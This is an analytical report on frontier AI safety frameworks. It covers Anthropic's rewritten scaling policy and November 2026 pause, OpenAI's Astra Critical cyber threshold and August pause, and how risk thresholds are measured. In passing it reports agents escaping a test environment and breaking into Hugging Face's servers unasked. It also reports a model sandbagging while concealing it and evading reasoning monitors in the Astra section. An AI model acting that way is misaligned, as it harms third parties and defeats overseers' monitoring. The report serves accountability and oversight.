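The columns differ most for AI that can automate AI research. Under the recommendation, a developer should make a strong argument that nobody, including a team backed by a major state, will become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the model or stealing it. The argument should also cover the developer's own staff, including the chief executive. Anthropic itself plans to fund unconventional security research, log all its critical development work and use AI to check the logs for problems, examine its models'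 behaviour systematically, and publish the findings. It could complete all of this work without reaching the level of safety that the recommendation describes.

Many of the plans appear as dated goals in a separate document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic wrote that these are "not hard commitments but rather public goals" on which it will openly grade itself. Anthropic can change the goals, but says it will try not to lower one merely because it missed it.

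A duty to delay work survives only in an appendix, where it depends on what competitors do. Version 3.4 describes three situations:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay work as needed until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
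| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | To match or exceed the competitors' protection, and to delay work as needed until it does |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar cost or less | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying |

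A model is "highly capable" if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. The company judges this mostly by whether AI is doubling the pace of AI progress. Anthropic also judges the evidence about competitors, and it concedes that it will often have too little information to know whether a situation applies.

Neither promise to delay covers a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. That is arguably the most dangerous case, and it may be the current one. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

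### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic's main argument is that the danger to the public depends on all developers together, so if a careful company stops while others carry on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The careful company would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models, and with it some of its influence. Anthropic admitted that "this situation has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

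Its second reason was that the thresholds had proved ambiguous, a difficulty Karnofsky had described. Claude now passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial that the company supported gave unclear results, and by the time such studies finish, more powerful models have replaced the ones they tested.

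Ambiguity explains why the thresholds failed to win support from governments and rivals, since a company that is unsure whether its model is dangerous has a weak case for asking others to stop. It is a less convincing reason for Anthropic to drop its own duty, because the company faced the same ambiguity in May 2025 and applied the safeguards anyway.

Anthropic also doubted that it could meet the higher levels alone. RAND, a research institute, has described a security standard meant to withstand all-out attacks by the most capable cyber powers. It judged that meeting this standard is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. Meanwhile the American government had shifted its focus from regulation to competitiveness. Anthropic considered defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so that it could comply easily, but decided that this would defeat the purpose of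 the policy. Retreating openly was more honest than setting levels that sounded strict but required little.

### What is still fixed

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic still listed version 3.4, in force since 8 July, as the current one. It contains more dates and procedures than the early versions did:

| Duty | When it applies | Who decides that it applies |
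|---|---|---|
| Publish a risk report | Every three to six months | Nobody needs to |
| Keep the report current | It must describe models as of a date no more than 30 days before publication | Nobody needs to |
| Publish an analysis of a model used only inside the company | Within 30 days of determining that its risks significantly exceed those already analysed | Anthropic |
| Get a full outside review of a risk report | When the report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out important information | Anthropic's managers, board or trust |
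| Commission an outside check on whether it followed its procedures | About once a year | Nobody needs to |
| Get approval for a change to the policy | Every time, from the board, after consulting the trust | Nobody needs to |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust helps choose Anthropic's directors. Since April 2026 it has also been able to demand an outside review of any risk report. It must approve the reviewers, who may not have a financial stake in Anthropic. The company asks reviewers to publish their comments within 30 days of receiving the report.

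In the misalignment section of its *Risk Report* (August 2026), Anthropic argues through eight numbered claims that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against the company's intentions, and then lists ways the argument could be wrong. Each risk report must also record where Anthropic departed from the safeguards it described last time and which roadmap goals it missed.

Nearly all of these duties concern documents. Suppose Anthropic trains a model that could help a well-funded team design a new pathogen, and its security could not stop a hostile state from stealing the weights. The 2025 policy would have required Anthropic to hold the model back until stronger safeguards were in place. Version 3.4 lets it proceed if it applies protections at least as strong as those of ASL-3, says in its next report whether it meets its own recommendation for the industry, and explains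 why the benefits justify the risk. The board and the trust must also both approve the report if a major part of Anthropic's case is that rivals' models are just as dangerous.

The 30-day limit for models used inside the company also has a weakness. The 30 days start when Anthropic determines that a model poses significantly greater risks, so the company can delay the deadline by putting off that determination.

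The first outside reviews show both the value and the limits of a duty to report. METR reviewed two parts of the August report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal version. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any of it, and did neither. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but considered it "plausible" that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI research.

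That is a public disagreement about whether a trigger had occurred, and no outsider had the evidence to raise it in 2023. Readers still cannot settle it, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers go faster. METR had kept the right to tell readers about the redactions and how informative the missing evidence was.

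### The four tests before and after

| Test | Policy of 2023–25 | Version 3.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Can others see a breach? | Hardly. Anthropic ran the tests and judged which risks were acceptable | Yes for a late or missing report. No for most decisions about the models themselves |
| Can others attribute it? | Yes. The duty was Anthropic's alone | Yes for the reports. The recommendations are addressed to the whole industry |
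| Does a breach have consequences? | Only through staff, customers and public opinion | Much the same, and continuing to train a dangerous model may not be a breach |
| Can the company change it first? | Yes, with board approval and a public change log | Yes, in the same way |

Breaches of the new policy are easier to see, because anyone can tell whether Anthropic has gone more than six months without a risk report. But enforcing a commitment takes more than seeing breaches, so this alone doesn't make the new policy more enforceable.

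But the commitments outsiders can now enforce matter less. Under the old wording, an engineer who thought the safeguards were inadequate could tell a manager that the policy required the company to stop, whereas now the engineer can say only that the next report has to mention the problem. Staff do have more ways to complain. Anthropic accepts anonymous reports of breaches, promises not to retaliate, and shows the unredacted risk reports to at least 200 employees. (Until July it had promised to show them to all staff with ordinary clearance.) These channels help people report breaches, but the policy now forbids much less.

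Anthropic has always been able to change the policy easily. In 2025 it had promised to publish changes before they took effect, but under version 3.4 it may publish them the day they take effect. A notice period of even two months would give staff, reviewers and journalists time to object, and Anthropic has never offered one. The company deals with California's legal requirements in a separate document, not in this policy.

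### Did Anthropic break its promise?

Critics say it did, and much of their best evidence comes from Anthropic. The company wrote that it had chosen to restructure the policy "before we reach these higher levels", and that the race it feared had not yet happened. For more than two years it had told the public, its recruits and lawmakers that it would stop if its safeguards fell behind. A promise to pause is valuable only when pausing hurts, and Anthropic removed the duty to pause as that moment approached. It had also made its earlier edits, on the ASL-4 tests and on insiders, shortly before the terms they changed would have applied.

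Anthropic replies that it always called the policy a living document. The company followed its own procedure for changing the policy, explained its reasons at length and kept the old versions online. This answers any accusation of concealment, but it does not help someone who relied on the promise, because the same procedure allowed the company to withdraw any promise at any time.

Its defenders can also point out that the duty was never quite unconditional. The 2024 and 2025 versions had a footnote that allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross a threshold without equivalent protection, as long as Anthropic acknowledged the danger and pressed the government to regulate. The rewrite made this exception general, so it no longer required a particular competitor to be close to a particular threshold.

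The most serious reply is that a lone pause helps careless rivals. This argument is strongest against a long pause, during which rivals could overtake Anthropic and stay ahead. But it is hard to reconcile with the company's belief in a "race to the top", in which competitors copy each other's good practices. Anthropic credits its 2023 policy with prompting OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks within months. If rivals do follow its lead, some may also drop commitments after Anthropic does.

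It is more accurate to say that Anthropic withdrew its promise than that it broke it, since as far as outsiders know, the company never trained or released a model in breach of the policy in force at the time. The difference hardly matters to anyone hoping to hold Anthropic to its word, because withdrawing a promise before it applies leaves the company as unrestrained as ignoring it would.

### The delay of November 2026

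The new policy's first serious test came that autumn, when Anthropic determined on 10 November that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, based on what it expected from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) found this disclosed in an amended filing for the company's share sale, but found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. The company wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications". METR had published its doubts about the July models on 5 November. On 6 November Cotra (2026), a METR researcher who had not worked on the assessment, wrote in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already. It is not known whether either publication hurried Anthropic's determination.

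In the 2025 version, a dramatic acceleration of AI research was one of the thresholds that required safeguards stronger than ASL-3, and Anthropic would have had to put them in place or stop. Under version 3.4, the determination triggered the company's plans for research, monitoring and reports with outside review.

On 30 November, Amodei announced a pause. According to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026), the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks for its next model. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its classifiers against misuse improved, and limited internal use of one such model until it had done more tests. It was moving more than 100 technical staff from advancing its models to safety and security work. Smaller research projects continued, and Amodei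 said they would recover some of the lost time "but far from all".

Anthropic paused because it had decided that the next generation of models required "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had at that time", according to the passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). This is almost exactly the logic of the 2023 policy, in which a more capable model has to wait for better safeguards. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay, and he did not present it as a requirement of the Responsible Scaling Policy. In April, version 3.1 of the policy had made explicit that Anthropic remained free to pause whenever it saw fit.

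Anthropic paused although it had no duty to, just as Google had withdrawn from the drone contest without a published ban on weapons. This is evidence for leaving companies room for judgement, but it also shows that outsiders lose the ability to check their decisions. Anthropic has not published the higher standard, so nobody else will be able to tell in January whether the company has met it. Amodei said the delay would continue if he was not satisfied with progress, which leaves the decision with him and his colleagues.

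The announcement included one rule that someone inside the company could check. Anthropic will not use a newly trained frontier model in its first 14 days for research that makes models more capable. Amodei recommends that the law require at least 60 days.

Throughout *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei wants the law to demand more than he will do alone. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but argues for slowing it down. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that he wants legislation to block the training or deployment of models past certain thresholds unless safety improves to match. This would put every company under the kind of duty that Anthropic gave up in February. His position is consistent with the argument about collective action, and such a law would also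 bind his competitors. Campaigners can fairly ask why Anthropic does not keep to the thresholds it proposes while it waits for the law.

### What the retreat cost

The public reaction to the rewrite is almost impossible to measure, because Anthropic published it on 24 February 2026, the same day Hegseth demanded that the company drop its limits on military use. In one week, Anthropic gave up a promise it was free to change on its own and kept two limits written into a signed contract. Any loss of customers or reputation that spring could have come from either event.

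In November Anthropic raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering on record. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the shares rose when Amodei announced the six-week delay eleven days later. One day's trading is weak evidence, and six weeks is far shorter than the open-ended halt that the old policy could have required. Still, the rise is some evidence against the idea that the market will always punish a company for stopping.

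Anthropic seems to have lost more goodwill among people who work on AI safety. Nolan describes "mounting criticism" from that community, which the company once counted as its closest ally. The rewrite was probably only one of the causes. Ortutay attributes the growing pressure on the industry to incidents in which models appeared to evade human instructions.

Amodei's account suggests that staff should have been the group most likely to penalize Anthropic for dropping a responsible practice. He writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of such a practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. If so, dropping the best-known practice should have made recruiting harder. Anthropic has published no figures showing whether it did. Its employees may have accepted the argument about careless rivals, or thought the alternatives were worse.

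### Whether the early versions changed anything

A promise can do some good before a company withdraws it. Anthropic says that it developed its classifiers to comply with the ASL-3 standard, and that some other companies have since built similar ones to guard against biological weapons. It also says the policy made clear to a growing staff that launching a model required safeguards. This fits what Painter reported from the companies he advised.

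The evidence comes mostly from Anthropic, which has an interest in believing that its policy worked, and nobody can know what the company would have done without the promise. Its founders worried about biological weapons, so it might have built the classifiers anyway. But Anthropic's account is specific, and the timing supports it. The company described the ASL-3 standard in 2023, published plans for meeting it in October 2024 and had the safeguards running when it needed them in May 2025. Anthropic still promises to maintain or improve those protections, even though the duty that produced them has ended.

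The Frontier Safety Roadmap is meant to keep this effect without the threat of a pause, and so far it has worked on modest goals. In February 2026 Anthropic set itself the goal of becoming, by 1 January 2027, at least as good at finding ways around its own safeguards as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. It had only "moderate confidence" of success. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that the company met this goal on 6 October. By April it had also met its goals of launching its security research projects and writing an internal report on data retention.

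Anthropic grades these goals itself, and if it misses one, it only has to say so. None of them would burden the company nearly as much as a halt in training. A more demanding goal is due soon. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company has promised a policy framework on how fast AI development should go. The framework is due in the same month that Anthropic plans to start training the model it delayed.

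## OpenAI's critical cyber threshold and the Astra pause of August 2026

In August 2026, OpenAI slowed work on a model called Astra after finding that it might have reached a threshold the company had published in April 2025. The published text required OpenAI to halt development at that threshold, whereas no published rule required Anthropic's delay in November 2026. The Astra case is therefore a rare chance to compare a company's commitment to halt with what it did. But a serious security incident at OpenAI a few weeks earlier could by itself explain much of the slowdown.

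### What the framework required

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of its frontier safety framework, covers the dangers of biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up its own improvement. For each danger, it sets two capability thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI must have safeguards against misuse before it releases a model that reaches High. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it. One reason is that such a model could attack OpenAI's own systems from the inside.

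A model reaches the Critical threshold for cyberattacks if it can do either of these things:

- Using tools but no human help, it can find and develop working "zero-day exploits of all severity levels" in "many hardened real-world critical systems". (A zero-day exploit is an attack through a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about.)
- Given only "a high level desired goal", it can devise a novel strategy for attacking well-defended targets and carry it out from start to finish.

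OpenAI must then "halt further development" until it has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". Elsewhere in the framework, it also promises that safeguards will "sufficiently minimize" the risk while development continues. In April 2025 it had written a two-page security standard, approximately, for High models but none for Critical ones. It said it expected to update the framework again before any model reached Critical. The duty to halt was therefore a fallback in case a model reached that level before OpenAI had decided how to handle it.

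OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a threshold. An internal Safety Advisory Group, whose members the company's leadership appoints to one-year terms, reviews the test results and makes a recommendation based on "holistic judgment" rather than a fixed score. The chief executive, or someone they designate, makes the final decision and can do so without the group. The board can reverse that decision.

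The framework also has an escape clause that lets OpenAI lower its own requirements for a danger if another company develops or releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first "rigorously confirm" that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change publicly, and remain more protective than the other company. The announcement condition is the most useful to outsiders because it would make secretly relaxing the requirements a clear breach. OpenAI did not invoke the clause in its posts about Astra, although Anthropic and Meta also disclosed that summer that their models had broken into outside systems.

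### The events of August

In the July incident, OpenAI's agents, which did not include Astra, escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models were running with reduced safeguards so that testers could see their full abilities, and nobody had told them to target Hugging Face.

On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had Critical cyber abilities. It had reached this conclusion the night before, after several days of tests, according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company was introducing stricter security, including isolated test environments, limits on network access and better protection for the model's weights, and pausing any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet the new requirements. Axios' *OpenAI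 slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* suggested that this could be the first time a leading AI company had committed to slowing one of its own models because of cyber risks.

OpenAI disclosed more on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had paused reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, as were a "significant number" of other jobs involving Astra or cyber abilities. OpenAI also planned to revise the Preparedness Framework.

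The large run restarted on 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was the company's first model to meet the Critical threshold. In expert-led tests, Astra had found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. OpenAI still judged its safeguards sufficient for release, with the most advanced cyber abilities limited at first to a small group of testers. It released the model on 3 September.

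OpenAI released Astra only 27 days after the first warning. Outsiders cannot tell how long the episode delayed the model, because OpenAI had not announced a release date beforehand. The company said the security work brought "great cost and delays" to its research. It estimated that the new monitoring added roughly 20% to the computing power needed to run the monitored models. That is a substantial continuing expense, but much smaller than the cost of abandoning a model.

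### Comparing the text with what OpenAI did

| What OpenAI had written | What it did |
|---|---|
| It would halt development of a Critical model until it had specified a Critical standard | It paused Astra work that fell short of new security rules and let other Astra work continue |
| It would have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk during development and before release | It added isolation, encryption and monitoring, and judged the safeguards sufficient |
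| It would publish its findings for major releases | It announced the possible Critical rating 27 days before release, then published a long report on release day |
| It expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical | It announced a plan to do so after finding that Astra might have reached Critical |

OpenAI went further than it had promised on disclosure. Under the framework it could have said nothing about Astra until the release.

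A critic could most plausibly accuse OpenAI of breaching the duty to halt, since it never stopped all development of Astra. On 18 August, some training and testing was going ahead because it met the new rules. Axios wrote that the framework required OpenAI to "slow down" development, but the word in the framework is "halt".

OpenAI could argue that the duty had not yet begun. The duty applies to models that have reached the threshold, and OpenAI did not confirm that Astra had done so until 1 September, after the largest run had restarted. This defence is weak, because it would let a company avoid halting by taking longer over its tests. It also conflicts with OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements, in which the company wrote that it had treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule out that they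 had.

OpenAI's duty to halt lasts only until it has "specified" what a Critical standard requires, which gives the company a better defence. On 7 August it announced a set of stricter controls, and if those controls amounted to the standard, work that met them could continue. But eleven days later OpenAI was still describing requirements that it had "defined and started implementing" over several weeks, and it did not present any of them as the Critical standard that the framework called for. The framework does not require OpenAI to publish that standard, so the company could end its duty to halt by writing a private internal document.

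OpenAI complied with its promise on a generous reading and probably fell short on a strict one. The generous reading makes some practical sense, because a complete halt would also have stopped the work of testing Astra and making it safer, which OpenAI says it moved to the new secure environments first. But the company could have written an exception for that work into its promise.

### Whether the safeguards were sufficient

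The promise to "sufficiently minimize" risk is even harder to check. According to the April 2025 forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because its sections on safeguards did not state how sure OpenAI had to be that the safeguards worked.

OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests designed to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Under the framework, the company is supposed to choose a pass mark for each safeguard, but it reported these scores without one, so readers cannot tell whether 91.5% was a comfortable pass or a narrow one. The figure also excludes the effect of OpenAI's classifiers, so it probably understates the overall protection.

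OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra is better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at hiding things from the automated monitors on which much of the new security depends. These monitors read the model's written reasoning and watch its actions. In one experiment, testers told the models to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge and to conceal that they were doing so. A monitor with access only to the written reasoning caught nearly every case with Sol but fewer than 11% with Astra. Monitors that also had access to the model's actions did much better in some other tests, catching every attack on a planted target.

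OpenAI's case for release therefore relies partly on Astra being less likely to misbehave. The company built a test from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that led to the July incident, and planted forbidden targets around them. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. This is encouraging, but on 9 September, six days after Astra became available, OpenAI amended the report to stress that a lack of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in every setting.

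### Did the threshold cause the pause?

A company whose models have just broken into another company's servers has obvious reasons to stop and fix its security, whatever its framework requires. If the incident caused the whole slowdown, the Astra case is poor evidence that thresholds restrain companies.

The dates suggest that the two-week training pause was a response to the Hugging Face incident rather than to OpenAI's conclusion about Astra. OpenAI wrote on 1 September that the pause came after the incident and was meant to strengthen its training systems. On 18 August the company had described the pause as though it were over, so it must have begun by 4 August, before OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra on the night of 6 August. That same week, Michael Dalton, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, told a security conference that the company had started "consciously slowing down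 research to enhance security", Axios reported.

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI had also stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters if they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It allowed these runs again fairly quickly in a limited, more secure form, and neither step depended on a rating for Astra.

Other measures are easier to trace to the threshold. On 7 August OpenAI began requiring monitoring whenever Astra used tools, but for other models as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol it required monitoring only during reinforcement learning and evaluations. It also paused Astra work that did not meet the new security rules. Astra had no part in the incident, so the incident alone does not explain why OpenAI singled it out. The system card also describes OpenAI imposing strict controls after the incident, then stronger ones once it determined that Astra might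 be Critical.

Either event could have led to the hold on the largest training run, which was for future versions of Astra. In its August post, OpenAI attributed its heightened urgency to both events. The company did not say when the hold began or which event prompted it.

OpenAI has an interest in giving the threshold some of the credit, since following a plan looks better than responding to a breach. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* paraphrases the company as telling reporters that the new measures were "not simply a reaction" to the breach. But the specific measures for Astra make it hard to dismiss the threshold as an excuse invented afterwards, particularly as its definition had been public since April 2025.

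The two causes probably reinforced each other. After the incident, staff may have been more willing to conclude that they could not rule out the worst rating, and the security work already under way would have made a further pause easier. OpenAI was also under outside pressure at the time. *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026) describes lawmakers stepping up efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill. The Trump administration was also working on a process for evaluating models before release.

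Without a threshold, OpenAI would probably still have slowed down that summer but done less about Astra in particular. It might also have told the public less. The threshold gave the company a ready-made way to announce that an unreleased model was dangerous. It also gave everyone else a definition and a promised response to compare with what happened.

The incident also exposes a gap in the threshold. Astra was the first model OpenAI rated Critical, so the models that broke into Hugging Face had no such rating. Yet they carried out a real attack that nobody had asked for, which at least resembles the part of the definition about pursuing a broad goal against a well-defended target. Whether Hugging Face was "hardened" or the attack "novel" is debatable, but a company relying only on the Critical threshold would have had no duty to halt before the break-in.

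### Whether it came too late

The duty to halt did not apply before Astra, but OpenAI had other reasons to act earlier. It had treated its models as High for cyber abilities since February 2026, and at that level the framework already called for safeguards against a model acting on its own in large-scale internal use. OpenAI could perhaps argue that a test is not large-scale use, but the danger is much the same in both.

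Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, criticised OpenAI for not monitoring the model that escaped. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said this was because the company had underestimated what the model could do. Constantin called this "the awkward part" of the new rules. OpenAI had mainly monitored the work it considered most dangerous. It extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools for its most capable models only after the break-in.

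The company was also late in writing the Critical standard, and was still defining its requirements while Astra was in development. It had published the framework nearly sixteen months before the warning about Astra, and had promised to start work on safeguards once a model seemed likely to cross a threshold. With a standard already in place, it could have checked Astra's training environment against a written list on the first day.

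In OpenAI's defence, the test results that prompted the warning were only a few days old, and OpenAI announced its conclusion within a day of reaching it. A standard written in 2025 might also have protected against the wrong things. Anthropic had found it hard to specify safeguards for models several generations away, and OpenAI learned much about its own weaknesses from the July incident. These are good reasons to revise a standard often, but they do not explain why OpenAI had published none.

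### What outsiders could check at each date

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|
| 7 August | OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical and paused some work | Whether the definition and promised response matched the framework, but not the test results or which work had stopped |
| 18 August | OpenAI disclosed the training pause, the hold and the planned revision | Whether this account was consistent with the first one |
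| 28 August | The large run restarted | Nothing, because OpenAI did not announce the restart until 1 September |
| 1 September | OpenAI confirmed the rating and judged the safeguards sufficient | Selected test results, without the pass marks |
| 3 September | OpenAI released Astra | The full system card, some outside test results and the behaviour of the public model |

By the time outsiders could check the most, it was too late to influence the release. Before then, they could check OpenAI's statements against the framework and against each other, but they could not independently tell whether a training run had stopped. A company could announce a pause and continue the work with little risk of discovery unless an employee spoke up. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this.

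The United States government knew somewhat more. A White House official told Axios that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plans to delay the release. Voluntary notice is useful, but a company can choose when to give it and what to include.

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which was responsible for the ratings. OpenAI said the team still existed. If the report was right, the company reorganised the people who assess catastrophic risks just before their most important decision, but outsiders had only the two conflicting accounts.

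Independent testing filled a little of the gap. The British government's AI Security Institute examined Astra before release and found abilities that could help it evade monitoring. However, the institute had limited time and could not complete its tests of Astra working as an agent, the setting that matters most after July. It did not test whether Astra evades monitors and made no claim about how easy the model is to monitor overall. METR's late-August report concerned the Hugging Face incident, so it could not settle whether Astra's safeguards were good enough.

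Three small additions to the framework would have made the pause much easier to check. OpenAI could have promised to publish the Critical standard before resuming any work, to announce a restart before it happened, and to let an outside body inspect its records of which training runs were active. None of these would have required OpenAI to reveal Astra's attack methods.

### Revising the framework while its trigger was active

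When OpenAI announced on 18 August that it would revise the framework, it already suspected that Astra had reached the threshold. The timing is a reason to be wary, because a company in that position knows which terms would constrain it. Anthropic had also loosened terms in its policy shortly before it would have had to meet them.

OpenAI had a better excuse than most for revising its framework, which was plainly unfinished. It had no Critical standard and gave little detail on the risks of training, as opposed to release. The company said the new version would combine monitoring, alignment (making models behave as intended) and security across training and deployment. The announcement was no surprise, because OpenAI had predicted in 2025 that the framework would need an update before its models reached the Critical level.

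OpenAI rated and released Astra under the 2025 text. To its credit, it did not remove the duty to halt in order to release the model. But it left the text incomplete, and the requirements it applied to Astra are scattered across several blog posts and a system card.

As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published its revised Preparedness Framework, though its leaders proposed new limits for the whole industry at the end of November. On 28 September the company wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that companies should have to document their safety arguments before continuing any major reinforcement learning run, and that it was "working on a framework to codify these practices". OpenAI's *Safety* news page listed no new version from 7 October to 9 November, a period in which the company introduced a model made for cybersecurity work. In October, *Securing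 our frontier model training environment* described stronger containment, and on 18 November *Managing frontier AI risk* set out the company's safeguards from training to release. Both are OpenAI blog posts about current practice.

OpenAI had set no date for the revision, so it is not formally overdue. In the framework, OpenAI promises to review the text at least once a year and "potentially" update it. A review that changed nothing would satisfy that promise, and outsiders might never hear of it.

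The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI wrote for regulators, repeats the definition of Critical cyber ability almost word for word, under the name "Tier 3", but leaves out the duty to halt development. In it, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model without further protection if the remaining risk is too high, and to publish and justify material changes to the document within 30 days, as California requires. The promise to halt is in the Preparedness Framework, which sets no such deadline for its own changes, although OpenAI (2026) described it in May as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI can therefore change that promise with less explanation than it must give for changes to the *Frontier Governance Framework*.

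OpenAI could reduce suspicion about any revision to its framework by agreeing that a model that may have crossed a threshold stays under the old terms unless the new ones are stricter. It could then fix a poor framework during a crisis but could not excuse itself from the duty the crisis had triggered.

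## Choosing and measuring a threshold

OpenAI took more than three weeks to confirm its suspicion that Astra had reached the company's Critical cyber threshold. METR thought Anthropic's July models might already have crossed a threshold that the company had not yet declared crossed. Both companies had promised to act when a model reached a threshold, but informed people could disagree about whether one had. How easily they can settle such a disagreement depends on what the threshold measures.

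Companies and lawmakers have mostly used four kinds of trigger:

| Kind of trigger | A real example | What it takes to check |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10^26 operations, in California's 2025 law | Records of the training run, or a good count of the chips |
| Test score | xAI's limit of fewer than 1 answer in 20 "restricted queries" | The questions and the model |
| Described ability | Google DeepMind's level for help with weapons of mass destruction | Tests, plus expert judgement about what they mean |
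| Rate of progress | Anthropic's threshold for AI that can "double the rate of progress" | Years of measurements, plus an explanation of what caused the change |

### Training compute

Compute here means the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which a developer can estimate before training starts. If a company uses 100,000 chips that each do 400 trillion useful operations per second, together they do 4 × 10^19 operations per second and reach 10^26 after about 29 days. An inspector with the purchase records could make a similar estimate without seeing the model, and the model's behavior can't affect the result.

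President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and California and New York later put the same figure into law. The European Union presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses systemic risk, but its regulators can also designate smaller models.

Lawmakers chose compute because more of it had generally produced more capable models, not because a model becomes dangerous at exactly 10^26 operations. Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that this assumption was weakening, because companies were getting better results from methods such as letting a model reason for longer before it answers.

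Efficiency is probably the bigger problem. If developers learn to train an equally good model with a third of the compute each year, a model that needs 10^26 operations today will need about 10^25 in two years. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used less than 10^26 operations. On the forum LessWrong, backslashN (2026) noted in *backslashN's Shortform* that the figure includes the later stages of training, and called the disclosure really bad news for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large groups of chips. Another commenter replied that Anthropic's largest models may still be above the threshold. Even so, the threshold is no longer a good way to identify leading models, because some of them fall below it.

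### Test scores

xAI's August 2025 framework set numerical limits on test results that a model must meet before release. The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries, on subjects such as biological and chemical weapons. It must also be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a public test of whether pressure makes a model contradict the answers it otherwise gives.

These clauses leave little to argue about, and they make it obvious how lenient the second limit is, since a model that lied in 49% of cases would pass. They also measure how a model behaves when asked, not what it can do, so someone who got around its refusals could get help that the test never detected.

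Whoever runs the test can still influence the result. Suppose the test has 200 questions and the model's true answer rate is 6%, slightly over the limit. It would still pass by luck about 23% of the time, by answering fewer than ten questions. If the company tried four new sets of questions, the model would have about a two-in-three chance of passing at least once. A promise based on a test score should therefore also fix the number of questions and attempts.

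Tests also become less useful as models improve. The newsletter Understanding AI traces the history of MMLU, a broad exam for language models. GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020, and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model cannot legitimately score much above 93%, and companies have stopped reporting the results. A pass mark on such an exam separates weak models from strong ones for a few years, until every new model clears it. Claude was already clearing quick tests of biological knowledge by the time Anthropic rewrote its policy.

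### Described abilities

Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. In the September 2025 version of its framework, a model reaches the first level for biological, chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale".

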